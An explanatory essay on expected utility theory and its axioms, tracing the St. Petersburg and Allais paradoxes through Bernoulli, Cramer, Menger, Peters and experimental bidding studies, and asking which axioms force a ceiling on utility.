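# The Allais and St. Petersburg paradoxes and the limits of expected-utility maximisation

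## What do expected utility and the two paradoxes say?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice between options whose outcomes are uncertain. It says that a rational agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, averages those numbers weighted by probability, and prefers the option with the highest average. Two old puzzles pose problems for the theory. The St. Petersburg paradox, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713, concerns a game of chance whose average payoff is infinite. The Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, concerns two fairly ordinary choices that many people make in a combination no expected-utility maximiser could make.

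The basic object of the theory is the lottery, a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Any option with known odds counts, so an operation with a 99% success rate is a lottery, and a sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome. When the prizes are money, the simplest way to value a lottery is by its expected value, which is found by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. Blaise Pascal proposed this in 1654, in letters to Pierre Fermat about how gamblers should split the pot when a game ends early. One argument for it is that a gambler's average winnings approach the expected value over many repetitions. But the philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, describes choices for which expected value is a poor guide. Nobody should stake their last dollar on an even chance of $2 if losing means going hungry. And most people would take a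 sure $100 over a coin flip between $50 and $150, which has the same expected value, and they don't seem irrational for doing so.

Expected utility deals with such cases by putting the utility of each outcome, a number for how desirable this agent finds it, in place of the money amount:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose an agent's utility for a prize is the square root of its dollar amount, and the choice is between $100 for certain and a coin flip that pays $256 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip has the higher expected value, $128 against $100. Its expected utility is ½ × 16 + ½ × 0 = 8, while the sure $100 has a utility of 10, so the agent takes the sure money. The agent's certainty equivalent for the flip, the sure amount it finds exactly as good, is $64, whose square root is 8. (Strictly, the utilities should attach to the agent's total wealth and not to the prize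 alone.)

### The four axioms

Nothing so far justifies averaging utilities. An agent might instead care mostly about the worst outcome, or about how widely the outcomes spread. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed this problem in 1944 by starting from preferences instead of utilities. They proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would.

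Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when it finds them equally good. Write pA + (1−p)B for a mixture, a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The conditions, which appear with small differences of wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), are these:

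- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B worse than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If C ≻ B ≻ A, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. For any C and any p greater than 0 and at most 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

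Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. It holds automatically if an economist defines preference as whatever a person picks. But if a preference is a judgement, someone may have no settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence, the money pump, which is a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it certainly worse off. For example, someone who finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back.

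Many people object to continuity when one of the outcomes is death, because they feel that no chance of dying is small enough to accept for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing a street carries a tiny chance of a fatal accident. This reply works for ordinary stakes. It is evidence that people do not treat death as infinitely bad, but it leaves open whether a rational agent could treat any outcome that way.

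Independence is appealing because only one outcome of a lottery ever happens. Suppose an agent must choose between a mixture of A with C and a mixture of B with C. If the agent gets C, the choice made no difference. Otherwise it gets A or B, and its opinion of C seems irrelevant to which of those is better.

Working with mixtures also requires assuming that only the final probabilities matter, however many stages of chance produce them. H. Orri Stefánsson lists this as a separate axiom in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. It implies that winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row is exactly as good as winning £5,000 by drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight. An agent who prefers the coin tosses because they enjoy the suspense violates this axiom.

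### From the axioms to the average

The von Neumann–Morgenstern representation theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the average comes from. A traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam, the worst outcome, is assigned a utility of 0, and Cardiff, the best, a utility of 1. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a ¾ chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) is set to ¾.

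If the traveller is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence implies that replacing Bangkok with its equivalent, the ¾ chance of Cardiff, leaves the lottery exactly as good as before. The only possible outcomes are then Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is ½ × ¾ = ⅜, which is also the expected utility of the coin flip. The same procedure works on any lottery: each prize turns into some chance of the best outcome, the chances add up, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger total. So this traveller, whose only stated preferences concerned Bangkok, has to prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) to the coin flip, because 40% is more than ⅜.

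Independence makes the replacement legitimate whatever else the lottery contains, so a prize contributes only its probability times its utility. Value is therefore linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff adds 0.01 to a lottery's value whether the chance of Cardiff rises from 0 to 1% or from 99% to certainty. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence, because if two lotteries both contain C with probability q, the term q·u(C) appears in both sums and cancels.

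### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 for Amsterdam and Cardiff was arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would get 4, and the traveller's preferences would be the same. In general, u and a·u + b represent the same preferences for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. We can still say that the step in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, since this holds on every such scale. We can't call Bangkok "three quarters as good" as Cardiff, because that ratio depends on where we put the zero. The preferences also give no basis for comparing utility between people. Two travellers can share all these preferences even though one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad of the three.

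The numbers have even this much meaning only because they are based on preferences between lotteries. A ranking of sure outcomes alone would allow any numbers in the right order, so their averages would be meaningless. For example, a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of outcomes but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

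The figure of ¾ for Bangkok came from a single preference between a holiday and a lottery, not from a measurement of pleasure. This is why theorists write that an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. The utility function summarises the agent's preferences and implies nothing about what the agent feels or computes.

Theorists disagree about whether utility is anything more than a way to represent preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allais was among those who took it to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, while many decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century, and economists today, treat it as a convenient representation. The difference matters for attitudes to risk. Stefánsson imagines two people who both insist that a second £50 is worth as much to them as the first. One eagerly accepts an even gamble between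 winning and losing £100, while the other refuses because they dislike gambling. Someone who infers utility from preferences would say that the person who refuses has a utility function that flattens as money increases, whatever that person insists. Someone who believes utilities are real could say that the person might value money linearly and have a separate aversion to risk, which expected utility theory has no place for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised this limitation, writing that within their framework a "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction".

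### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Most decisions, unlike bets on a roulette wheel, do not come with known odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such decisions. He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, the act of breaking a sixth egg into an omelette yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy a set of axioms, they determine a utility function (again up to scale and zero point) and a unique probability function, which plausibly represents the agent's beliefs. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, for instance, presumably thinks heads is more likely.

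Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: states of the world in which two options give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Let E be some event, such as rain tomorrow, and consider four acts:

| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Suppose acts f and g have different outcomes only if E happens, and the same is true of f′ and g′. Suppose also that if E happens, f′ has the same outcome as f, and g′ has the same outcome as g. Then an agent who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. This principle is reasonable only when the choice does not change the odds of E. A smoker who divides the future into "I live long" and "I die early" cannot apply it to the decision to quit, because quitting changes how likely each of those is.

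### Three uses of the theory

How much a counterexample damages expected utility theory depends on what the theory is for. Some economists and psychologists use it to describe and predict how people choose. If people systematically depart from it, that is evidence against it as a description, and researchers should look for a better one.

Other writers use expected utility to prescribe how people should choose. On this use, people's departures from the theory don't refute it, just as errors in addition don't refute arithmetic. A critic has to argue that the departures are reasonable. Stefánsson reports that the dominant view among economists is that expected utility may fail as a description of choices under risk but remains unchallenged as a standard for them. Philosophers are more divided.

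The third use is as a modelling assumption. The theorist supposes that an agent maximises expected utility, at least roughly, and infers from its choices what it wants and believes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey did this in 1926 to measure degrees of belief. Buchak, who calls this the interpretive use, notes that occasional lapses need not undermine it. If someone nearly always carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain, it is still sensible to conclude that they dislike getting wet. Regular departures are a bigger problem, because the theorist may mistake them for evidence of what the agent wants.

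Researchers now model AI systems this way too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models complied with the four axioms before fitting utility curves to their choices. Models that generated reasoning before answering complied more often than models that answered directly. The researchers estimated utilities only for the reasoning models, since fitting a utility function presupposes coherent preferences.

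### Where the paradoxes press

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one toss, and the prize doubles with each additional toss. The expected value is infinite, yet half the time the player wins only $2, and most people think the game is worth only a modest sum. If the prizes double in utility instead of dollars, the expected utility is infinite too.

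That result needs infinitely many possible outcomes and a utility function with no upper limit. It also conflicts with continuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains for prizes of infinite worth. A gamble that offers any chance above zero of playing a game of infinite worth, and $1 otherwise, is better than a sure $2. Continuity requires some mixture of the game and the $1 to be exactly as good as the $2, but none is. The representation theorem stated above covers only finite sets of outcomes, so it does not apply to the game, and Savage's treatment of acts with infinitely many outcomes requires a bounded utility function.

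The Allais paradox requires only three modest prizes. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second, and many of them stand by both choices on reflection, although the combination violates independence. A ceiling on utility would make the St. Petersburg game worth a finite amount, but it doesn't resolve the Allais paradox, because no assignment of utilities to $0, $2,400 and $2,500 produces both preferences.

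## What is the St. Petersburg game worth in money?

In the St. Petersburg game each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible outcome adds the same amount to the expected value:

| First head on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Chance of winning this much or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 7/8 |
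| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 15/16 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | $2ⁿ | $1 | 1 − 1/2ⁿ |

The table never ends, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet seven players in eight win $8 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25 to play, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators agree. At that price, a player loses money 15 times in 16.

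The game has no finite expected value. Half the time the player wins $2, and the other half the player faces the same game again with every prize doubled. If the expected value were a finite number x, it would therefore satisfy x = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2x. This simplifies to x = 1 + x, which no finite number satisfies.

### From dice to coins

The St. Petersburg problem began as a dice game in a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli sent to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. The letter, which poses five problems, opens *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Richard Pulskamp's translation of the exchange. In the fourth problem, a player rolls a die until a six appears and receives one coin for each throw. This game has infinitely many outcomes, but its expected value is exactly six coins. In the fifth problem the prizes grow faster,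 for example by doubling with each throw (1, 2, 4, 8), which makes the expected value infinite.

Montmort replied that the last two problems were not difficult. Nicolaus then used the shortcut above to show him the difficulty: x = ⅙ × 1 + ⅚ × 2x, which gives x = −¼. He took this absurd answer to mean that the expectation was "more than infinity", and added that anyone who paid such a price would certainly lose, since a six must come up after finitely many throws. He concluded that the averaging rule was wrong and that very improbable cases should be ignored. Montmort kept promising a proper answer, but in 1716 he wrote that he was "absent-minded and lazy" and asked for more time.

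The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in a letter of May 1728. His prizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, half the dollar prizes in the table. He wrote that no person of good sense would give 20 coins to play. He explained that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it.

Cramer offered two calculations. In the first, he supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) would please him no more than 2²⁴ would. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a coin each, and all the later ones together contribute one coin, so the game is worth 13 coins. He admitted that this was not quite right, because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So in the second calculation he took the utility of a prize to be its square root:

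½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … = 1 + √2/2 ≈ 1.71

This figure is an expected utility. The equivalent amount of money, called the certainty equivalent, is the sum whose square root is 1.71, or about 2.9 coins. Cramer made this conversion himself, but some later accounts confuse the two numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, gives 2.9 as the expected utility. For the dollar version of the game, the expected utility is about 2.41 and the certainty equivalent is about $5.83.

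Nicolaus thought Cramer had shown why the price should be finite, but not why people actually refuse to pay 20 coins. He thought they regard winning that much as practically impossible, and so refuse without asking how much pleasure a hundred million coins would bring. If they treat every probability of 1/32 or less as zero, the game is worth two coins. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

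### Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm

Nicolaus also put the problem to his cousin Daniel Bernoulli, who was working in St. Petersburg. Daniel's answer appeared in the proceedings of the academy there in 1738 and in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). The paper begins with a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. Daniel thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse it at that price. If both judgements are right, the ticket is not worth the same amount to everyone.

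His own rule was that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so an extra ducat adds half as much utility for someone twice as rich. Adding up many small gains under this rule gives the logarithmic utility function u(w) = log w, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

For a player with no other wealth, the utility of a $2ⁿ prize is log 2ⁿ, or n × log 2, so the expected utility of the game is log 2 times the average number of tosses. That average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2. The expected utility is therefore 2 log 2, which equals log 4, and the certainty equivalent is $4. Daniel used Cramer's smaller prizes, in ducats, and calculated a certainty equivalent of two ducats.

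Daniel didn't think many people had no wealth at all, because he counted the ability to earn as wealth. He observed that a beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty in exchange for never begging or working again. He found that the game is worth about three ducats to a player with 10 ducats, four to one with 100 and six to one with 1,000. Beyond that, each doubling of the player's wealth adds about half a ducat, so a player would need roughly 300 billion ducats for the game to be worth 20. In the dollar version, under logarithmic utility, someone with $1,000 would pay at most about $11, and a millionaire about $21.

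Daniel supported the rule by applying it to ordinary business. A merchant is waiting for goods that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they arrive, at a time of year when five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the expected loss is only 500. On the logarithmic rule, the merchant should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and take the risk if it is above that. This sensibly explains why people buy insurance at a price that leaves the insurer a profit. But the example supports diminishing marginal utility in general more than it supports the logarithm, and Daniel thought Cramer's square-root theory almost the same as his own. Both curves make the game's value finite only because the prizes are sums of money that grow no faster than doubling. Neither curve helps if the prizes are in utility instead of money.

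When Nicolaus read a draft in 1732, he called the theory ingenious but said it did not solve the problem. He wanted to know what one player fairly owes another for the chance to play. Two years earlier he had asked how much A must pay B to be released from an obligation to play the game once with B. A judge settling that dispute presumably should not set a higher price because B is rich. The usual answer to such a question was the expected value, but this game's expected value is infinite. Expected utility theory does not supply a fair price either, because it answers Daniel's question of what the game is worth to a particular person.

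### When the bank has a limit

In 1731 Daniel had suggested another solution, which was to consider how much the bank can pay. Suppose it can pay at most $2ᵏ, and pays that amount for any longer run of tails. The first k tosses contribute $1 each, as before. The chance that all k tosses are tails is 1/2ᵏ, and in that case the player gets $2ᵏ, which adds one more dollar. The expected value is k + 1 dollars.

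| Most the bank can pay | Expected value |
|---|---|
| $1,024 (2¹⁰) | $11 |
| about $1 million (2²⁰) | $21 |
| about $1.1 billion (2³⁰) | $31 |
| about $1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) | $41 |

Making the bank a thousand times richer adds only $10 to the game's expected value. If the richest plausible casino can offer a game worth only $41, it isn't strange that people won't pay thousands to play it. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) call this the traditional rebuttal of the paradox in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*.

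This seems right as advice to someone in a real casino, but it is a weaker defence of the theory. The puzzle was whether a rule that values games by their average gives good advice, and one can test that rule on games nobody will ever offer. If the bank had no limit, the price under the rule would rise from $41 to everything the player owns, although the player would still have a 15 in 16 chance of winning $16 or less. If it is unreasonable to pay a fortune for the unlimited game, the rule is wrong about that game, whatever it implies about games with a limit.

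The unlimited game is also harder to exclude than it first appears. The prize is always finite, so a bank could toss the coin first and raise the money afterwards, or a central bank could write a cheque for it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less, though one could define the prizes by what they buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson also argue that if a player gives even a one-in-a-billion chance that the bank can keep its promise, the expected value is infinite again. The limited-bank reply therefore works only if the player is completely certain of the limit, and people are rarely that certain of anything.

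### Growth over time

Playing the St. Petersburg game many times does not reveal a fair price, because the average winnings do not converge to a finite amount. In a simulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, the average win jumped to about $5 after some 200 games, sank, jumped again after each rare large prize, and was only about $7.75 after roughly 20,000 games.

In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) argues that the expected value is the wrong average. It averages over all possible outcomes, as if the player could share winnings with copies in parallel universes. A real player experiences only one sequence of events and, in Peters's view, should care how fast wealth grows along it.

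The two averages can point in opposite directions. Suppose a bet increases your wealth by 80% on heads and halves it on tails. Expected wealth rises by 15% per round. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90, so someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

Peters applies the same reasoning to the St. Petersburg game. A player with wealth w buys a ticket for c. If the first head comes on toss n, wealth changes by the factor (w − c + 2ⁿ)/w. Over many rounds these factors multiply together, and each one turns up in a share of rounds close to its probability. The growth rate per round is the logarithm of the resulting average factor, and since the logarithm of a product is a sum, it comes to

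g = Σ (1/2ⁿ) × ln[(w − c + 2ⁿ)/w]

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The player should buy if g is positive. This is exactly the expected change in utility for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, so it gives the same prices: about $11 for a player with $1,000. It also forbids any bet that carries a chance of bankruptcy. Peters insists that the logarithm here is not a utility and has nothing to do with anyone's psychology, because it comes from the fact that wealth multiplies.

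That is an assumption, however. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), the logarithm enters because the argument supposes that a player can reinvest any gains. If winnings simply added up over a series of fixed-price games, the same reasoning would give the ordinary average, which is infinite. The argument also needs repetition, whereas Nicolaus asked about playing once. Peters replies that no decision is isolated and that a player will face equivalent gambles again, but he accepts that his solution does not apply where that condition fails.

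Three economists rejected the argument in Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*. Their first point is that expected utility never needed parallel universes. It ranks probability distributions, for one person and one occasion if need be, and to use it you only have to imagine outcomes that may not happen, as everyone does when making a risky choice. Their second point is a counterexample. You have $10,000 and face three rounds of one of two processes:

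- Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 in every round, for certain. You end with less than half a cent.
- Process B multiplies your wealth by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round that it multiplies it by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. You end with $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, and otherwise with essentially nothing.

Almost everyone would choose process B, even though process A has the higher growth rate. In powers of ten, A's rate is −3 per round and B's is about −19, because B's disaster is so extreme that its logarithm outweighs its tiny probability.

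Peters could answer that three rounds is not the long run, and that someone who stayed in process B for 10,000 rounds would probably meet the disaster. But Doctor and colleagues point out that one can build a similar example for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and worse. The example also counts equally against logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes the same way. The growth argument does give an investor who reinvests over a long period a good reason to act as if utility followed Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, but it doesn't establish what a single game is worth to anyone else.

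### What people bid

People bid less than most of these figures. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) ran the game for real money with 20 students at Duke University, using prizes of $1, $2, $4 and so on. They gave each student $5 or $10 a week in advance so it would feel like the student's own money. Each student named a bid, then the researchers drew a random price and sold the student a ticket at that price if the bid was higher. Students did best by bidding what the game was really worth to them, because the bid affected only whether they bought a ticket, not what they paid for it. The median bid was $1.75.

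Another 220 people, mostly readers of a *New York Times* article who had volunteered for surveys, said what they would pay for a hypothetical ticket. The median answer was $1.50, although one person said $50,000. Nearly half said $1 or less, which means they were unwilling to risk any money, since the smallest prize is $1.

Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, this version is worth $2 to someone with no wealth and about $6 to someone with $1,000. The real-money group was small, so its close match with the hypothetical answers is weak evidence that real stakes make no difference. But both medians are far below the 20 coins that Cramer and the Bernoullis considered too much to pay.

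Hayden and Platt also offered hypothetical versions of the game that stopped after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 flips, with expected values from $2.50 to $8.50. The typical bid was $1.50 or $2 each time and did not rise with the expected value. Doubts that the bank could pay can't explain a low bid for the shortest game, whose top prize was $8. When the researchers changed the smallest prize to one cent, 50 cents or $4, bids changed in proportion. If people bid low because they doubted the bank or had little use for huge sums, they should have bid more relative to the prizes when all the prizes were tiny.

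Hayden and Platt suggest that people value the game by its median payoff, which lies between $1 and $2. The psychologist Michel Treisman had earlier proposed an "expectation heuristic", in which people estimate how long the game will last and bid the prize for a game of that length. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that both experts and novices bid in line with this heuristic. The two proposals are hard to separate in the standard game. The average game lasts two tosses, and the prize for a two-toss game in Hayden and Platt's version is $2. Logarithmic utility gives the same value for a player with no wealth.

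Cox and colleagues designed a sharper test of expected value, using games that an experimenter could pay for. In 2007 they offered 30 people in Magdeburg nine games, each with a different maximum number of tosses, from one to nine. A game paid €2ⁿ if the first head came on toss n, and nothing if no head came. The game with at most N tosses therefore had an expected value of N euros, and it cost 25 cents less than that to play. Participants used their own money, and the experimenters carried out one of each person's nine decisions, chosen at random. Anyone who maximised expected value would have accepted all nine games.

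| Maximum tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €0.75 | €1.75 | €2.75 | €3.75 | €4.75 | €5.75 | €6.75 | €7.75 | €8.75 |
| Share who accepted | 87% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

Twenty-six of the 30 participants turned down at least one game. The games were finite and the largest possible prize was €512, so people avoid St. Petersburg gambles even when neither infinity nor the bank's ability to pay is an issue. Their caution is understandable, because a player who pays €8.75 for the longest game loses money about 88% of the time.

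It is harder to explain with Bernoulli's curve. A person with logarithmic utility and more than about €2,000 should accept all nine games, and nearly any student has more than that if we count future earnings as wealth, as Bernoulli did. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general theorem about this kind of difficulty. An experiment by Kroll and Vogt, which Hayden and Platt describe, is also hard to explain with the curve. In that experiment, a delay doubled instead of a prize. People tend to seek risk when the outcomes are delays, so diminishing marginal utility should not have held them back, but they still put a low value on the gamble.

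## Does the paradox return when prizes are measured in utility?

Bernoulli's logarithm gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value, and would still do so if the prizes grew tenfold with each toss instead of doubling. But in 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the paradox returns if the prizes grow much faster than that. Suppose a player has no other wealth and their utility is the base-10 logarithm of their dollars, so that $100 has a utility of 2 and $10,000 a utility of 4. The game pays $100 if the first head comes on toss 1, $10,000 on toss 2, $100 million on toss 3 and, on toss n, a sum written as 1 followed by 2ⁿ zeros. The prizes then have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. The tenth prize alone has 1,024 zeros. With Cramér's square-root utility, prizes of $4, $16, $64 and so on are enough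 to make the expected utility infinite.

The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit. For every n, some prize must have a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If the game pays that prize when the first head comes on toss n, every outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Only an upper limit on utility prevents this, because expected utility is an average and can't exceed that limit.

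Peters disputes the result for logarithmic utility, arguing in *Menger 1934 revisited* that Menger's paper contains mathematical errors that invalidate its conclusion. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replied that the proof works if one compares playing the game with receiving an arbitrarily large sum. A player with logarithmic utility will never pay a price that could leave them with nothing, however large the prizes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This limits what they will pay to play. But if the same player is offered either a free ticket or a sum of money, they take the ticket, whatever the sum, so the game still has no finite value.

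### A game better than any of its prizes

From here on, the player wins a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility if the first head comes on toss n, and winning nothing is worth 0. Every prize has finite utility, but the agent's preferences about the game still violate the continuity axiom. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility over lotteries with finitely many outcomes, has transitive preferences, and respects dominance, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

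1. Cut the game off after N tosses, so that the player gets nothing if no head has come by then. This version has finitely many outcomes, and its expected utility is N.
2. The full game dominates the cut-off version, so it is better than a sure prize worth N. Since N can be any number, the game is better than every prize, including every prize it could pay.
3. Let A be nothing, B a sure prize worth 1 unit, and C the full game. A is worse than B and B is worse than C. Continuity therefore requires some chance q of playing the game, with nothing otherwise, that is exactly as good as B.
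4. If q is zero, the mixture is just A, which is worse than B. If q is above zero, choose an N larger than 1/q and substitute the version that stops after N tosses. The substitution makes the mixture worse, but its expected utility is still q × N, which is more than 1. The original mixture is therefore better than B, and no value of q works.

For example, a one-in-a-million chance of playing has a higher expected utility than one unit for certain, because even if the game were capped at 1,000,001 tosses, that chance would be worth slightly more than 1.

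The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it absurd to prefer a wager to each of its payoffs when the bettor cares only about the payoffs. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover accept the conclusion, arguing that the cut-off versions of the game give a principled reason to pay any finite amount for the full one.

### Which axioms put a ceiling on utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility when lotteries have finitely many prizes. Someone who maximises expected money over such lotteries satisfies all the axioms, and that person's utility has no upper limit. The representation theorem that Fishburn (1970) proves for these lotteries in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* therefore places no bound on utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims that Ramsey's, von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's systems all rule out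 unbounded utility, arguing that continuity excludes infinite value. But excluding infinite value doesn't impose a ceiling, since every whole number is finite and there is no largest one.

Whether utility needs a bound depends mostly on which options the agent has to rank:

| Axioms | Options the agent must rank | Must utility be bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries with finitely many outcomes | No |
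| The same axioms plus a dominance condition | Also lotteries with an infinite list of outcomes | Yes |
| The same axioms without a dominance condition | Also lotteries with an infinite list of outcomes | No |
| Savage's seven postulates | Every assignment of outcomes to states | Yes |

Fishburn's dominance condition is weak. It requires only that a lottery be no worse than a prize y if all its outcomes are better than y, and no better than y if all its outcomes are worse. If utility had no ceiling, the first n prizes of a St. Petersburg lottery would contribute at least n to its utility, and by the dominance condition the remaining prizes couldn't lower the total by much. The lottery's utility would then have to be larger than every n, but no such number exists. Without the condition, Fishburn constructs preferences over prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on that satisfy continuity and independence,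 even though some infinite lotteries over these prizes have a value of zero. Those preferences are consistent but seem very hard to defend.

Savage did not foresee that his postulates implied a ceiling on utility. According to Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Fishburn and Savage discovered this later. In the proof in Fishburn's book, Savage's agent has to rank every possible act, and the postulates imply that some events have probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If utility had no ceiling, one of the acts would therefore be a St. Petersburg game. Call it f, and let g be the same act with a better prize on the event with probability ½. Both acts are better than every outcome. Savage's seventh postulate implies that if one act is better than every outcome of another, it is at least as good as the other act. So f and g are each at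 least as good as the other, which makes them equally good. But the sure-thing principle makes g strictly better, since it differs from f only by having a better prize on an event with positive probability. Utility must therefore have a ceiling, and a mirror-image argument shows that it must also have a floor.

Wakker blames the requirement to rank every act. He drops only that requirement from Savage's system and proves a version in which utility can be unbounded, provided the agent compares only acts with finite expected utility. This still covers many acts with unlimited outcomes, such as those whose utilities follow a normal distribution. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms with the same effect for lotteries. So an agent can consistently have unbounded utility and rank many infinite lotteries. But someone offered a St. Petersburg ticket can't use this approach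 to decide whether to take it.

### Paying to throw a win away

An agent who does rank the game faces a more practical problem. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine a woman, Lin, who values every dollar equally, so dollars can stand for units of utility. Suppose she has played the St. Petersburg game and won $1,024. An unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would give back her winnings and pay another $100 to play again. She would do the same after winning a billion dollars. Lin therefore knows before she sees her result that she will want to exchange it for a new ticket, even though the new ticket has the same odds hers had.

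This can make her certain to lose money. Lin owns an unplayed ticket, A. A seller across town offers her another unplayed ticket, B, plus $100 in exchange for A. The round trip costs Lin $50, and she decides to go. Before they swap, she learns that B's first head came on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. She values A at more than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have lost the $50 in the same way whatever B's result.

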